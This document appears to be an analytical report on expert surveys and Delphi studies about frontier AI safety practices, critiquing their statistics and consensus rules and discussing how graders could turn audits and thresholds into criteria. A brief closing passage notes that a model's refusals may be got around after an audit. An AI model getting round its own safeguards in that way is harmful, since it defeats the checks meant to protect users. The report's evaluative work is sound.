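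The responses to the two statements about governments have another possible explanation. Schuett and colleagues deliberately didn't specify which state actor would be "appropriate" in these statements, and they suspect that this made respondents hesitate about registering training runs. Respondents gave no reasons for their answers, so the survey data don't show which explanation is right.

### The practices respondents added

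The 50 practices that respondents proposed themselves cover several subjects that the researchers' list touched only lightly or missed:

- **Company structure.** Developers should be free to give up profit for the benefit of society, and should have an independent board with expertise in AI safety.
- **Staff and culture.** Developers should protect whistleblowers, encourage internal criticism, and teach new employees what responsible development involves.
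- **The public.** Developers should involve citizens and civil society in deciding which risks to consider and how much risk is acceptable.
- **Forecasting.** Developers should predict how often harmful incidents will occur, model catastrophes realistically, and later compare their predictions with what happened.
- **Disclosure.** Developers should say where their training data comes from, what labour practices lie behind it, and what their models cost the environment.
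- **Technical limits.** Developers should consider capping the size of models, or combine several smaller models that communicate in English so that people can read the logs.
- **Coordination.** Developers should agree on common practices for audits, red teaming and incident reports.

One respondent also wanted developers to limit harm to AI systems themselves, in case such systems are sentient.

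Only two of the 50 suggestions came from more than one person. Two respondents proposed an internal review board, and two proposed a "merge and assist" clause, in which a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. A few of the other suggestions overlap; for example, two are requests for realistic models of catastrophic risk.

Nobody voted on these suggestions, so each one shows only that at least one expert thought of the practice. A practice's absence from the main list doesn't show that it had low support. Whistleblower protection might well have scored above 1.5 if the researchers had asked about it, but a grader who took criteria only from the 50 statements would have no basis in this survey for including it.

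Another suggestion was that developers should set out "red lines" for their work in advance. The original list included a pause when dangerous capabilities appear, but no statement about whether developers should specify beforehand which capabilities would trigger one. The best-known survey of safety practices therefore did not measure support for such thresholds, which later became central to safety frameworks and most distinguish those frameworks from a general list of precautions.

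### Did developers' staff agree more?

Schuett and colleagues report that developers' staff had higher mean agreement (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16), and that both gaps were statistically significant (p < 0.001). If this is right, the people who would have to carry out the practices supported them most. But the comparison has two problems, one with the test and one with the averages.

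The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher value, with ties counting as half. The largest possible U is therefore the size of one group multiplied by the size of the other. For 25 staff from developers and 13 academics, that is 25 × 13 = 325. The paper reports U = 325,295, which is impossible for groups of these sizes.

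A number that large is possible only if the researchers compared individual answers instead of people. Each person rated about 45 practices, so 25 people produced more than 1,100 data points. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication, which Lazic (2010) defines in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* as treating observations as independent when they are not. Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36%.

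*The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* illustrates the error with ten patients who each give three blood samples. If a researcher analyses the samples as 30 separate cases, a result can look significant even though there are only ten patients.

Suppose that four of the survey's 25 respondents who work for developers readily choose "strongly agree" on any questionnaire. If we compare people, they count as four data points, and it is easy to see that four such people might have ended up in one group by chance. If we compare answers, they count as about 180 data points, which look like strong evidence that developers' staff think differently.

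The size of the distortion depends on how similar each person's answers are. By a standard formula, n answers are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between answers from the same person. The developers' staff gave about 1,120 scored answers, or 45 each. If r were 0.2, these would be equivalent to about 115 independent answers. If each person gave the same answer to every question, r would be 1 and the total would be equivalent to 25 independent answers, one per person.

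The researchers could have avoided this by averaging each person's answers first and then comparing 25 averages with 13.

For the second comparison, between developers' staff and civil society, the paper reports U = 1,106,715. This is above the maximum possible value, which would be 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 even if all 25 developers' staff and all 13 people from civil society had rated all 50 practices. The figure must therefore be a mistake or come from different groups.

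The averages also do not match the paper's own tables, in which Schuett and colleagues list each group's mean for every practice. Averaged over the 50 practices, these means are 1.42 for developers' staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. Giving more weight to the practices that more people rated does not restore the gap, because developers' staff and the other two groups combined then both average 1.44.

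The tables include 11 academics and 11 people from civil society, while the text lists 13 of each. This difference may explain part of the mismatch, but it cannot explain why the average for developers' staff differs, since the tables and text both include the same 25 people in that group.

So there is no good evidence that developers' staff agreed more overall. Because the gap may not exist, there is also less reason to accept either explanation of it, that people close to the technology see the need for the practices more clearly or that they endorse what their employers already do.

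The researchers found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice, though only a very large one could have passed their tests. Some of the larger gaps are still suggestive:

| Practice | Developers' staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
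| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Let rival developers' researchers examine models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Developers' staff were less supportive of practices that could stop their work or involve a government, and more supportive of scrutiny by other researchers. They rated notifying a government before release lowest of the 50 practices. Academics rated scrutiny by rivals lowest, and civil society respondents rated notifying other developers lowest, with a mean score of exactly zero.

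This pattern would make sense if people dislike practices that constrain them, but some gaps of similar size don't fit it. Developers' staff rated enterprise risk management lower than everyone else did (0.71 against 1.24) but rated board risk committees higher (1.61 against 1.08), though both would constrain a developer. The pattern could easily be chance. Across 50 practices, two or three differences between groups should look significant at the 5% level even if the groups think alike. Some of these means also come from very few people, as only 12 academics and members of civil society rated scrutiny by rivals.

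### How finely the survey can rank practices

Differences in who answered each statement cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the list. Thirteen of the 51 respondents skipped the statement on notifying other developers. If all 13 had strongly agreed with it, its mean would have risen from 0.44 to 0.89, which is still less than half the mean for pre-deployment risk assessments.

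A single answer can change the order near the top of the ranking. Red teaming came fifth with a mean of 1.76, and one person strongly disagreed with it. If that person had strongly agreed, the mean would have been 1.84 and red teaming would have come third, ahead of audits and safety restrictions.

More respondents would not fully solve this problem, because the scale has a ceiling. Forty-three people gave audits the highest possible score, and 42 gave it to red teaming. An expert who strongly favours both would give them the same score, even if they thought audits were ten times as valuable.

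The practices in the middle of the list are also hard to rank. The mean for board risk committees is 1.39, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.7. About 35 of the 50 practices have means in that range.

A grader could reasonably cite the survey to justify treating a pre-deployment risk assessment as essential and notifying other developers as optional. But the survey is not a good reason to weight audits above red teaming, or a board risk committee above an internal audit team.

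## What experts said when asked which measures would work

The 2024 survey, unlike the 2023 one, was about whether safety measures would work. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, developers carried it out well, and competent people oversaw it.

### How the 2024 survey worked

The researchers took 37 measures from published proposals, polled 15 people about them, and kept 27 for the main survey. Experts judged the measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. They could also answer that a measure was not feasible and explain their views in writing. In a separate question, they had to choose ten measures from the whole list.

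Of the 303 people invited, 76 responded. This 25% response rate was less than half that of the 2023 survey. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, whereas developers' staff made up about half of the 2023 sample. The rest included AI safety specialists and experts on the risks themselves, such as people who study critical infrastructure or discrimination.

This sample largely avoids the objection that respondents were approving their own employers' habits, but few of them would have had to run the measures they were rating. The response rate was also low. Even a measure that 91% of respondents thought effective had the support of only about 69 of the 303 people invited, and the results are little evidence of what those who did not reply thought.

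The instruction to assume good execution makes the answers easier to interpret. Without it, an expert might rate audits poorly because audits cannot find the problem or because companies would hire lenient auditors. With it, experts rate how effective a measure would be if done well. Suppose that a good audit halves a risk, a token audit does nothing, and one audit in four is good. Audits would then cut the risk by an eighth on average, but an expert could still truthfully rate a well-executed audit as effective.

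The 2024 survey asked respondents to assume that safety measures would be executed well, which is a strong assumption in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt best practices. If so, much of the remaining danger comes from poor execution.

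### The leading measures

The table gives the share of experts who agreed that each of five leading measures would be effective, as a range from the lowest to the highest figure across risks. The last column gives total agreement in the 2023 survey.

| Measure | Would reduce the risk (2024) | Developers should do it (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 96% and 92%, as two separate practices |
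| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 70–86% | 98% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | Not asked |
| Risk thresholds set by third parties | 51–78% | Not asked |

The order of the first three means little because their ranges overlap almost completely. At most 76 people gave each rating, so even in a random sample, the margin of error around a figure of 75% would be about ten percentage points.

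Support for some measures varied widely with the kind of risk. For at least one kind, more than a third of the experts did not agree that audits would be effective, and only a bare majority agreed that third-party thresholds would be. Support for whistleblower protections varied much less, possibly because employees can report any kind of danger, while auditors can find only those that can be tested for.

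A survey question about whether developers should commission audits cannot capture this variation. Someone grading a safety framework therefore has reason to check both whether the developer promises an audit and which risk the audit is meant to address.

Effective measures may still leave a great deal of risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The experts put the chance above 10% for 18 of the risks under business as usual, and for five, including weapons and cyberattacks, if pragmatic mitigations were in place.

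### Choosing only ten measures

Uuk and colleagues made each expert choose ten measures out of 27, so choosing one meant leaving out another. The 2023 survey had not required this trade-off. If every expert uses all ten choices, the average measure appears on 10/27, or 37%, of the experts' lists, however much they like the measures they leave out.

The first three measures in the table were also the ones experts chose most often, and each was on more than 40% of the lists. The right comparison for these shares is the 37% that a measure would get if people chose at random, rather than the ratings of 70% or 80%.

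Some measures with similar ratings fared differently when experts had to choose. Audits made the top three but whistleblower protections did not, even though whistleblower protections never fell below 66% in the ratings and audits fell as low as 62% for one risk.

However, the format favours broad measures. The 2023 survey listed incident reporting and the sharing of security information as separate practices, but the 2024 survey combined them, so an expert could select both with one choice. The risk assessment measure also included dangerous capability evaluations. Two of the three top measures therefore covered more than one practice, and some of their lead may come from how the researchers divided up the list.

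An expert choosing a set of measures will also avoid duplication. One who has chosen a thorough audit may leave out external red teaming because the auditors would do much of the same work. A low score in the forced choice can therefore mean that a measure is redundant, and a grader would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the measure is ineffective.

The ten choices also counted every measure equally, however much it would burden a company. Protecting whistleblowers might cost very little and a long audit might delay a release by months, but each used up one choice. A survey could give experts a fixed budget and a price for every measure, which would be closer to the decision a developer faces, but the researchers would first need believable prices.

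### What the experts doubted

Few experts thought any of the measures was impossible. They most doubted the feasibility of know-your-customer screening, in which a developer checks who its customers are before giving them access (9%); unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model (8%); and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough (7%).

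The 9% who called customer screening "not feasible" are a little surprising, since 33 of 38 people in the 2023 survey supported it and nobody opposed it. Those supporters may not have considered how a developer could screen people who download an open model, for example. Still, 9% is a small minority. "Not feasible" is also a strong answer, and an expert who thought a measure was possible but ruinously expensive would have had no reason to choose it.

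The written comments were more sceptical than the ratings. Some experts distrusted developers' self-assessments. Others questioned whether auditors would be independent of the companies they audit, or thought the methods for assessing these risks were too immature to rely on.

The first two doubts are about execution and oversight, which respondents had been told to assume were good. That may explain why pre-deployment risk assessments scored so well among people who distrusted internal assessments. An assessment by a company with a conflict of interest is not "well executed", so a respondent could follow the instructions, rate the measure highly, and then use the comment box to say why it might fail in practice. The high rating depends on good execution and oversight, so it does not give a grader reason to credit every risk assessment.

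Brundage and colleagues have since argued for independent audits of whole companies, partly because society would then not rely entirely on governments having the technical skill to check those companies. They say the benefits depend on audits being done well and at scale.

Immature methods are harder to fix by bringing in an independent auditor, because the auditor has the same tools as everyone else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists basic questions as unanswered, such as how to build comprehensive risk models with little historical data, and how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports to guide decisions.

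Uuk and colleagues warn against treating agreement that a measure is effective as an endorsement of it, because they did not ask experts about drawbacks. An expert could believe that a measure would greatly reduce the risk of a biological attack but oppose it because it would also shut out thousands of legitimate researchers. A list of measures ranked by perceived effectiveness is easy to mistake for a list of recommendations.

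### How far the two surveys agree

Pre-deployment risk assessments, third-party audits and incident reporting had strong support in both surveys. This is the best evidence that their support in 2023 did not just reflect who was asked or how. The second survey included few people from industry and some specialists in particular risks, its question made it harder to agree out of politeness, and respondents favored the same three measures when forced to choose. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers, so the surveys were not fully independent, but that seems unlikely to explain so much agreement.

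Every figure that can be compared is lower in 2024. Audits went from 98% to between 62% and 87%, and risk assessments from 98% to between 70% and 86%. It is tempting to conclude that some experts favour audits while doubting that they work, and for some people that is probably true. But the percentages cannot show how many, for several reasons:

- The 2023 question was about developers' conduct in general, and the 2024 question was about one risk at a time. A person who thinks audits are excellent against biological risks and useless against discrimination gives one "yes" in the first survey and a "yes" and a "no" in the second.
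- The 2024 respondents were told to assume good execution, which should have raised their ratings. In 2023, each person made their own assumption.
- The measures differ even when their names match. Only the 2024 survey specified technical access for auditors, for example.
- Different people answered, about a year and a half apart.

Neither team tested the effect of the question directly, by asking the same experts both versions or giving each version to a random half of them.

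The 2024 survey also covered measures missing from the earlier list, including whistleblower protections, which at least 66% of experts thought would be effective against each of the four risks. A grader who wants a criterion on whistleblower protections can cite the survey on their effectiveness, but not on whether they are worth the cost.

### A survey on what should happen at a threshold

Safety frameworks depend on thresholds, which the 2023 survey had hardly covered. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about 98 statements in September and October 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, mostly members of a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries. 166 took part and 116 finished. Among those who gave their sector, about a quarter worked in the public sector and 21.6% in the private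 sector.

The researchers used the same five-point scale as in 2023, but they defined their main terms. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer needs adequate safeguards. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm, and a training compute threshold is based on the computation used to train the model.

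The survey also included contradictory statements, so nobody could sensibly agree with all of them. Respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and more mildly rejected leaving this to governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). By contrast, no statement in the 2023 survey had a negative mean. Including contradictory statements is an easy alternative to a forced choice, and it shows what experts reject as well as what they favour.

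The experts surveyed on thresholds were often quite united, and their survey gave them more ways to show it than the 2023 survey did. A strongly negative mean also indicates consensus, since it shows that respondents largely rejected a statement. The statement that divided them most was that some thresholds should be based on training compute, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Twelve of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey had a wider spread, if the two papers calculated it in the same way.

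The results most useful to a grader are about what a developer should do once a model crosses a threshold. The table shows mean agreement.

| Response | Red line | Capability threshold | Training compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the company's board | 1.38 | 1.20 | – |
| Notify an independent public body | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Notify the government | 1.26 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Pause development and deployment | 1.27 | 0.83 | – |

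Pausing when the developer cannot put adequate safeguards in place scored 0.83. Several frameworks already promise something close to this. In 2023, the vaguer statement that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" scored 1.61. The samples differ, so the drop may not be due to the wording, but it is consistent with people supporting pausing in the abstract and becoming more cautious when they see the conditions.

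Support for telling the government also depended on the trigger. In 2023, notifying a government before any release of a powerful model scored 0.90. In this survey, notification scored 1.26 for a crossed red line and 0.65 for a crossed compute threshold. Some of the reluctance in 2023 may have been about having to report too much, although this sample also had many more people from the public sector, who may be more comfortable with informing governments.

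Respondents preferred accredited auditors for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. The statement that accredited third parties should do this scored 1.28. A version that also allowed unaccredited auditors scored 0.46, lower than letting AI companies do the checking themselves (0.79). The 2023 statement on audits, which did not mention accreditation, scored 1.80. A developer whose framework promises an audit by an unspecified "third party" may therefore not be offering what many experts want, and a grader would have good reason to look for the auditor's credentials.

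Respondents shared the doubts that experts had written down in the 2024 survey. They agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54), that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44), and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given capability level (1.13). On average, they were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule, such as never releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold.

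These results have some of the same weaknesses as those from 2023. One of the most popular statements was that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which could mean either that a threshold should remain valid as technology changes or that it should be updated often. The researchers meant the second but acknowledge that respondents may not have known this. They also acknowledge that asking so much about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Many people also dropped out, with about 160 answering the first question and about 113 the last.

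The thresholds survey gives better evidence of a split between industry and everyone else. Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They also tended to oppose using training compute to decide which models need more scrutiny (−0.17 against 0.79). Both gaps exceed three standard errors, which would seldom happen by chance, even across 98 statements. In 2023, developers' staff had been less willing than academics to notify governments before a release, though the sample was too small to tell whether that gap was real. The thresholds survey's private-sector group includes more than frontier developers, but its similar result makes the earlier gap easier to believe.

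## Surveys in several rounds and rules for declaring consensus

In the surveys on practices and thresholds, experts answered once and never saw each other's answers. Someone who misread a statement, or who missed a serious objection to audits, had no chance to find out and answer again. A Delphi study lets experts see the group's answers and revise their own. Some researchers have proposed using Delphi studies to grade the safety frameworks themselves.

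### How a Delphi study works

A typical Delphi study has four steps:

1. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, often with reasons for their answers.
2. The researchers summarise the answers and send everyone the summary, without names.
3. Each expert answers the same questions again and may keep or change the earlier answers.
4. The researchers repeat this until they reach a stopping point, such as a set number of rounds, a set level of agreement, or a round in which the answers hardly change.

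Researchers who continue a survey until people agree will tend to find agreement, if only because dissenters get tired. Stopping once answers are stable may instead reveal a stable disagreement, which is also useful to know. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi study, asked experts to reconsider statements that had between 70% and 85% agreement, and reported any that still fell short of consensus after the third round as areas of divergence.

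Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to status. A junior researcher may not want to contradict a famous professor in a meeting, but can easily disagree with an unsigned comment. Exchanging reasons is meant to clear up misread questions. Saeri and colleagues argue that experts who differ only because they misunderstood a definition can correct themselves in a later round, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

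One expert in their study first rated education as "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of many AI systems interacting, then changed the rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Another, who had published on the welfare of AI systems, thought the rest of the panel seemed a little uncomfortable with the topic and kept the original rating.

More rounds do not fix an unclear question. The panel also rated the risk called "AI welfare and rights", and after three rounds some experts were still rating harm to AI systems while others rated harm to people. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts. A Delphi version of the 2023 survey might have had the same trouble with "appropriate safety restrictions", unless its researchers had used first-round comments to rewrite the statement.

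### Drift towards the majority, and drop-out

The main worry about repeated rounds is that people may move towards the majority view because it is the majority view. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) looked for this in five Delphi studies of mental health professionals. The participants judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of functioning was relevant to treating people with schizophrenia. In the next round, they learned what percentage of the panel had called each aspect relevant, then judged each aspect again.

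The 628 participants who completed both rounds changed only 11.2% of their ratings, and half of them changed fewer than 8%. Agreement usually grew when participants learned that at least 75% of the panel had called an aspect relevant, and usually fell when the figure was lower.

Careless answering cannot explain the growth, since random changes would make a lopsided result less lopsided. New arguments from the panel cannot explain it either, because participants saw only percentages. The exact figure of 75% is less reliable, because the researchers had asked for as short a list as possible, which gave participants a reason to drop items with middling support. A panel with other instructions might have had a different turning point.

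An expert who learns that 90% of colleagues disagree has some reason to suspect a mistake, so following the majority can be sensible. But if 80 of 100 experts support a practice in the first round and 90 in the second, the ten who switched may have done so only because of the first 80, in which case they add little independent support. Anyone who cites a Delphi result should therefore look at the first round as well as the last.

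Giving reasons may offer some protection against conformity. Barrios and colleagues cite earlier work in which people changed their answers less after reading arguments than after seeing statistics. Saeri and colleagues showed their panel both.

Answers can also converge because participants drop out. In *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process*, a British study of which questions about newborn care most need clinical trials, 53.9% of the parents and former patients dropped out, against 13.7% of the doctors and researchers. Suppose 48 of 60 researchers and 16 of 40 patients support a proposal, for a total of 64%. If ten researchers and twenty patients then leave, and those who stay are typical of their groups, 48 of the remaining 70 people support it, so agreement rises to 69% although nobody has changed their mind.

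Agreement on a single item can change greatly between rounds. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports one item that 50% of the panel agreed with and 42% opposed in the first round. Agreement rose to 80% in the second round and 100% in the third. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether panelists were persuaded, conformed to the group or left the panel.

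The evidence on whether extra rounds improve the answers is mixed. Fish and colleagues recommend a Delphi survey over a single questionnaire for building consensus on what clinical trials should measure. But *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes data showing that later rounds do not always produce better results than the first. It adds that researchers usually use Delphi when they have too little data to make a decision, which also makes the results hard to check. Extra rounds probably increase agreement more than they improve accuracy.

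### What counts as consensus

Consensus can mean that experts agree with a statement or that they agree with one another, as *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* points out. If all 50 members of a panel strongly disagree with a statement, the panel is unanimous even though total agreement with the statement is zero.

Researchers have not settled on a rule for declaring consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies, found that 81% judged consensus by percentage of agreement, usually with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. Some counted only answers at one point on the rating scale, while others combined answers at several neighbouring points, so two studies with the same cut-off may have applied different tests. An earlier review covered in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

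Researchers need to choose a rule for declaring consensus before they see the answers. Otherwise, if 72% of the panel agreed, they could decide whether to report a consensus by setting the cut-off at 70% or 75%. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, object to choosing the rule afterwards, and the *Guidance on Conducting and Reporting Delphi Studies (CREDES) Checklist* tells researchers to define consensus in advance unless the study is exploratory.

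The headline of the 2023 survey used a simple majority, which is about the weakest rule available and which the researchers had not set in advance. Some stricter rules depend on how many respondents disagree, or on which ones. *Evaluation of interventions for informed consent for randomised controlled trials (ELICIT)* planned to include an item only if a majority considered it critical and no more than a minority considered it unimportant. *A Delphi Study to Strengthen Research-Methods Training in Undergraduate Psychology Programs* required 75% support within each group except students, with an exemption for groups of fewer than 12. Requiring support within each group would have suited the 2023 survey, because about half the respondents worked for developers and could have formed a majority almost alone.

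For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The invented example below, in which 100 experts rate two practices on the 2023 scale, shows how this differs from a majority rule.

| Answer | Practice A | Practice B |
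|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 10 | 45 |
| Somewhat agree | 70 | 35 |
| Neutral | 12 | 2 |
| Somewhat disagree | 6 | 8 |
| Strongly disagree | 2 | 10 |
| **Total agreement** | **80%** | **80%** |

Both practices easily pass a majority rule. The median answer for both is "somewhat agree", so the answers within one point of it are "strongly agree", "somewhat agree" and "neutral". Practice A has 92% of its answers in that range and 70% on the median, so it passes the stricter rule. Practice B has 82% in the range and 35% on the median, so it fails both of that rule's conditions.

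Unlike total agreement, the stricter rule accounts for the 18 people who oppose practice B. But the 45 people who strongly agree with B also count against it under this rule, because their answers are not at the median, even though B has the higher mean agreement (0.97 versus 0.80).

The same thing happens with real answers. The table below applies the 2026 rule to four practices from the 2023 survey, leaving out people who answered "I don't know".

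| Practice | Total agreement | Within one point of the median | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 98% | 84% | Yes |
| Complying with information security standards | 78% | 91% | 70% | Yes |
| Releasing powerful models in stages | 92% | 92% or more | 43% | No |
| Enterprise risk management | 57% | 92% | 39% | No |

Under the 2026 rule, security standards meet the bar for consensus and staged release does not, because supporters of staged release split almost evenly between "strongly" and "somewhat". That split hardly matters to a grader who wants to know whether experts favour a practice. The rule is better suited to questions such as how vulnerable hospitals are, where 3 and 5 are different answers, than to questions about whether developers should do something.

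Saeri and colleagues are also inconsistent about their rule. They require more than 60% of answers to fall on the median in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement, and in the notes to the charts they mention only the 90% condition. On that condition alone, all four practices in the table would pass, including enterprise risk management, which a quarter of respondents could not rate. A grader therefore needs the exact rule, and ideally the full spread of answers, to make much use of the word "consensus".

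### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. Experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

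The researchers unfortunately do not report an overall figure for how much answers changed between rounds, which is the main thing three rounds can add to a single survey. In later rounds, they also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. The data are public, so someone could still calculate how much answers changed.

For nearly all of the 24 risks, the median expert on the panel rated both general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing them. Members of the public and others affected by AI were mostly rated "minimally" or "moderately" responsible, though experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Some experts dissented. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that manufacturers held responsible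 for every stabbing would end up making only blunt knives.

Of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, so few of those who assigned this responsibility would have to bear it. The rating also combined three ideas: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A high score for developers is good evidence that they should act on a risk, but it doesn't indicate which practice they should adopt.

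With "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by companies and governments to reduce the risks, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 still exceeded 10% for five risks. The researchers counted, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Compared with business as usual, these efforts lowered the average estimate from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The other three risks were environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and concentration of power (11%).

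These figures are averages, and no consensus rule applies to them. The researchers say experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was. An average of 12% could come from ten experts who all say 12%, or from two who say 50% and eight who say 2.5%. In the second case, most of the panel puts the risk far below the average.

The estimates may also be too high. The panel may have attracted people who worry about AI, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They call their results consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, so the 12% estimate could be too high by enough that the real figure is nearer 1%. Even 1% would be a high probability for an event that could kill a million people. The count of five risks is less robust, because all five are within about two percentage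 points of 10%, which the researchers chose only as a reference level.

If the experts are roughly right, a developer could adopt every sensible and affordable practice and still leave a serious chance of disaster. A grader should therefore be wary of assuming that a framework with all the agreed practices makes the risk acceptable. It is hard to say how wary, because the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, and one expert may have imagined audits and incident reporting while another imagined strict licensing. Three of the five risks are also mostly outside what a safety framework can address, such as unemployment, which a pre-deployment risk assessment would do little to prevent.

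The panel rated risks and did not rate practices. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, attributes to the experts the conclusion that voluntary action needs rules and enforcement, but the researchers inferred this from the ratings. The conclusion may well be correct, and some experts made similar points in their comments, but the panel never voted on it. The paper is more careful, and suggests a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are, with the 2023 survey as one source of candidate mitigations.

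### A Delphi study that looked for disagreement

A Policy Delphi is a variant designed to bring out the range of views on questions that have no single correct answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI governance in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts they invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Only three of the 41 responses came from industry.

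In the second round, the researchers asked new questions and let new people join. Nobody revised an earlier answer, so answers were much less likely to drift towards the majority, but experts also had no chance to correct a misreading. In practice, the study was closer to two linked surveys than to the four steps above.

The survey's most useful feature was that experts rated the desirability and likelihood of many proposals separately. For example, 86% of respondents considered strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28% considered them likely. The gap was similar for citizen panels and other such ways to involve the public.

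Respondents agreed more than Ojanen and colleagues had expected. For instance, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 84% thought enforcement resources were important for EU regulation to keep up with new technology. The first result is not surprising, since so few respondents came from industry.

Some of the agreement came from how the researchers measured it. They added up the shares of the two neighbouring answers with the most votes, and called a total of at least 60% low consensus, 70% medium and 80% high. When they asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% said this was unlikely and 41% were neutral, which counted as high consensus. The proposal that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI had 58% in favour, which counted as no consensus, though it would have been an agreed practice by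 the majority standard of the 2023 headline.

Separate ratings for desirability and likelihood would have helped in the 2023 survey, where it was unclear whether respondents who did not support notifying other developers before a release thought the idea was bad or only unrealistic. A developer that omits this notice from its framework has a better excuse if experts think it is a good idea that rivals will never adopt than if they think it is a bad idea.

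## Turning an agreed practice into a grading criterion

Almost every respondent to the 2023 survey wanted frontier developers to commission third-party model audits. Imagine a grader who knows this and has two safety frameworks to compare. One promises an external review "where appropriate". The other names an auditing organisation, gives it eight weeks with each new model before release, and promises to publish its conclusions. The second promise is obviously better, but the grader cannot work out from the survey how much better, or how much either promise should count beside everything else in the document. To get from "developers should do this" to a grade, someone has to make four decisions:

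1. Specify the practice precisely enough that two graders would recognise the same thing.
2. Decide what counts as evidence of it.
3. Set levels, from no provision at all to the best that anyone could reasonably ask for.
4. Assign the practice a weight relative to the others.

### Specifying a third-party model audit

The 2023 statement on audits left nearly all the details open. Brundage and colleagues propose answers to many of the questions it raises, and their answers show how much a criterion has to specify.

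The first decision is who may audit. Brundage and colleagues want an outside organisation, and they do not consider a company's internal audit team independent enough. The lead auditor should hold no shares in the company, and payment should not depend on the result. Even then, an auditor may be lenient with a client that could hire another auditor next year. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor might find that limit hard to meet, so a criterion may need a higher limit or a different test. Experts in the survey on thresholds preferred accredited auditors, but requiring accreditation would not have worked in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create an accreditation programme.

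The auditor's access matters as much as the auditor's independence. At a minimum, the auditor needs to be able to query the model freely. To assess the worst the model could do, the auditor also needs a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses every harmful request in the audit may comply once someone finds a way around its refusals. The criterion also has to cover more than the public product, because a developer may have research models that only its staff use, versions for particular customers, and tools with wider permissions. An audit of the best-known model can be accurate and still miss a more dangerous one, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

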